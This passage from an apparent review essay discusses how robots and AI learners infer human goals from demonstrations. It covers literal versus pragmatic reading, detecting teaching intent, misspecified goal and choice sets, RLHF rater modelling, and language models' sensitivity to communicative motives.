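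Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's proof requires people to be almost perfectly rational and to have a separate move for each goal. They offer the claim about inaccurate models as another way to look at the problem, and prove no theorem about it.

An experiment could narrow the disagreement by having people work with both robots for many rounds and measuring how quickly they learn to get what they want. Neither paper did this. The people on the colored-tile grid never saw a robot respond to their demonstrations, and the players in the block game were simulated. Milli and Dragan suggest that simple robots may turn out better because people can teach them more easily. A literal robot offers less control but could be easier to understand, and it isn't obvious which would matter more to someone using it every day.

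### Working out who is teaching

A learner doesn't have to decide in advance whether it is being taught. People can often tell from a movement alone that someone is trying to communicate. Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, propose that people look for movements that would make little sense as attempts to change anything in the world, especially repetitive ones. Waving, for example, moves a hand back and forth through empty air, which achieves nothing except communication. Several kinds of experiment supported the idea, in communities both inside and outside the market economy.

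Ho and colleagues built an observer that does something similar. It starts out uncertain about which tile colors are safe and whether the demonstrator is trying to be informative, and it updates both estimates as it watches. It learned more about the colors from people who were showing than from people who were only playing. It also assigned the people who were showing a higher probability of teaching, but only by 0.09 on average. Looping back and forth over safe tiles is the sort of repetitive movement that Royka and colleagues describe, but it gave this observer only weak evidence of who was teaching.

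Context can be more informative than movement about whether someone is teaching. The four-year-olds who heard "Look, watch this" didn't have to infer from the adult's movements that a lesson was coming. A robot could treat eye contact or a spoken announcement as evidence of teaching, or have a button that people press before a demonstration. These signals would also help with experts whose ordinary way of working is already the clearest lesson, since their movements don't reveal whether they are teaching.

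If the learner is still unsure, it can average the two likelihoods. With a probability t that the person is teaching,

P(a | θ) = t · P_teaching(a | θ) + (1 − t) · P_literal(a | θ).

In the lawn example, when a robot sees the homeowner take the pavement, it puts the probability that walking on the grass is permitted at (1 − t) / (3 − t), which is 1/5 if t is one half. With the payoffs used earlier, the robot should ring the bell if t is below 0.6 and otherwise conclude that the grass is forbidden. If t is accurate, it does as well as the better of the two fixed robots.

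Watching the same person repeatedly also helps. A perfect teacher would take the same route every time, so a homeowner who takes the grass on Monday and the pavement on Tuesday can't be one. The robot can then interpret that homeowner's walks literally without changing how it interprets the neighbors' walks.

Averaging works well if at least one of the models is roughly right, which may be why the mixed model didn't fix Milli and Dragan's pragmatic robot. Even people who are trying to teach don't all do it the same way. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) draws on an earlier experiment in which people watched a learner take a route through a network and then revealed one connection the learner might not know about. The teachers' scores fell into two clusters. Those who did well seem to have worked out what the learner was missing, while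 the others relied on shortcuts such as pointing to the connection with the largest rewards. A learner that considers only "ideal teacher" and "not teaching" has no good model of someone who teaches by rule of thumb.

Asking is the simplest way to find out whether the person was teaching, and a question about intent ("Were you showing me something?") may be easier to answer than one about the goal. The robot should ask only when the answer could change what it does. It has no reason to ask if it would go round the lawn whether or not the homeowner was teaching.

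### Telling people how the learner reads them

A designer can also change how people behave instead of changing the learner. In the ranking, a literal robot does at least as well with a person who is teaching as with a literal person. Explaining to people how a literal robot interprets them should therefore help, or at least do no harm, as long as they want the robot to get the answer right.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations like this work. People compared short clips of a vehicle driving on a grid, where each move subtracted 1 point, a coin added 1 and reaching the goal added 50. A learner may assume that people choose the clip that earns more points (the partial return model) or the clip with fewer bad decisions (the regret model). A clip in which the vehicle collects a coin while driving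 away from the goal may earn more points than one in which it heads straight for the goal without reaching it, even though the second clip contains better driving.

The researchers wanted people to answer in the way the learner assumed, without changing what they wanted the vehicle to do. They tried three methods:

- They showed people the quantity that the learner's model assumed they were using. Their answers then followed the model closely, but a developer can't normally do this, because calculating the quantity requires already knowing the reward function.
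- They trained people to apply a particular model, which also worked well.
- They changed only the wording of the question. This had a significant effect for some models in some settings.

Training worked less well when people had to apply it to an unfamiliar task. In a follow-up experiment, people trained on one of the models didn't follow it at all in the new setting, possibly because applying it was too tiring. A developer may therefore have to train people separately for each task, or settle for asking them a better question.

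Even without any training, people can also change their answers because of what they believe about the learner. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which annotators often adjusted their answers when they thought these would shape a learning system, sometimes overriding their own judgment to instill a norm. So telling a rater "your answers will train an AI" may lead someone who would have answered literally to teach instead. A developer who then fits a model that assumes literal answers would mistake the norm for the rater's own preference. Recording what raters knew when they answered would at least let the developer check for this.

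### Goals and options missing from the learner's list

Both the literal and the pragmatic reading assume that the person's true goal is among the goals the learner considers. If it isn't, the learner will settle on a wrong goal even if it weighs those goals correctly.

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studied this problem with people who physically push a robot arm to correct its movement. Suppose someone pushes an arm carrying coffee away from a laptop, but the robot only knows about keeping the cup upright and staying close to the table. If the robot takes the push at face value, it could learn that the person doesn't want the cup close to the table. But such a correction typically isn't the best way to achieve any of the goals the robot is considering. The robot in the paper therefore estimates how relevant a correction is to those goals,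 and learns less from it if it seems irrelevant to all of them. In a study with a real robot arm, this reduced the unintended learning.

This remedy conflicts with the earlier one. When a movement is inefficient under every known goal, Bobu and colleagues would have the robot learn less from it, but Royka and colleagues treat the inefficiency as evidence that the movement is a message. People who loop over orange tiles to show that the tiles are safe aren't taking the best route under any of the eight reward functions, so a robot that discounts behavior that seems irrelevant could miss the lesson. Conversely, a robot that expects lessons might look for a message about table height in the push away from the laptop.

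The person's next actions could help the robot tell the two cases apart. In the κ model, a teacher gains nothing more from informative behavior once the observer is certain of the right goal. So if the robot shows what it has inferred, a teacher who sees that it is right should go back to acting efficiently, while someone whose goal isn't on the list should keep making the same correction. No one has tested this on a robot, and a teacher who can't see what the robot has learned wouldn't know when to stop teaching.

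The learner can also be wrong about what else the person could have done. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging made it the only one they noticed. A robot that assumes they also saw the cheaper, larger pack concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

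Freedman and colleagues simulated different versions of this mistake on grids with lava, a goal and a penalty for each step. In most cases the robot behaved as well as it would have with the right list of options. It did worst when its list wrongly included the best route as one the person could take and also left out some routes the person did have. The loss then averaged 2.06 and reached 24.7, compared with an average of 0.23 when the list included that route but left out nothing the person could do.

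In one such case, the person had only two routes to choose from, both bad, and took the one with slightly less lava. Every other route on the robot's list was shorter and had less lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted to spend a long time walking through lava, the opposite of the truth.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err on the side of assuming too many options, and that the robot could check its list with the person when a choice looks unrealistic. Their robots were all literal, however. Assuming too many options may be more dangerous for a pragmatic robot, because it infers more from what a person didn't do and so needs to know more about what they could have done. Suppose a sprinkler was running on the lawn, so the homeowner had to take the pavement. The walk is then no evidence about whether the grass is permitted, and the robot should leave the probability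 that it is permitted at 1/2. A literal robot that doesn't know about the sprinkler lowers that probability to 1/3, and a pragmatic one lowers it to 0.

### Language models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether a language model can tell teaching from ordinary behavior just by observing what someone does. In the closest experiments, the model is told which kind of information it is getting, or it reads written messages instead of observing behavior.

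Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old models, estimate the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in a noisy picture. Each model then saw a number labeled either as another player's advice or as that player's real answer, which the model had "spied", and could revise its own answer. Both models moved less toward advice than toward spied answers, as people do, and moved more when the players were cooperating than when they were competing. The experiment tests suspicion of deliberate signals, but a learner with a helpful teacher often has to do the opposite and infer more from a deliberate act than from an incidental one.

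The language models were much worse at taking motives into account outside such tidy settings. When Wu and colleagues had them judge products from 300 sponsored advertisements in YouTube videos, the models' judgments correlated at less than 0.2 with those of a rational model that accounts for the speaker's trustworthiness and incentives. Prompts that drew attention to intentions and incentives raised the correlation substantially.

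A model may also detect an intention without using it. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) tested whether six models could tell if someone sharing something wanted recognition or an evaluation. A simple classifier could read the sender's intention from the internal activity of all six, but three didn't act on it by default. An explicit instruction corrected this, as did adjusting the model's internal activity directly. But an adjustment strong enough to work could also make a model follow the inferred intention even when the person had explicitly asked for something else.
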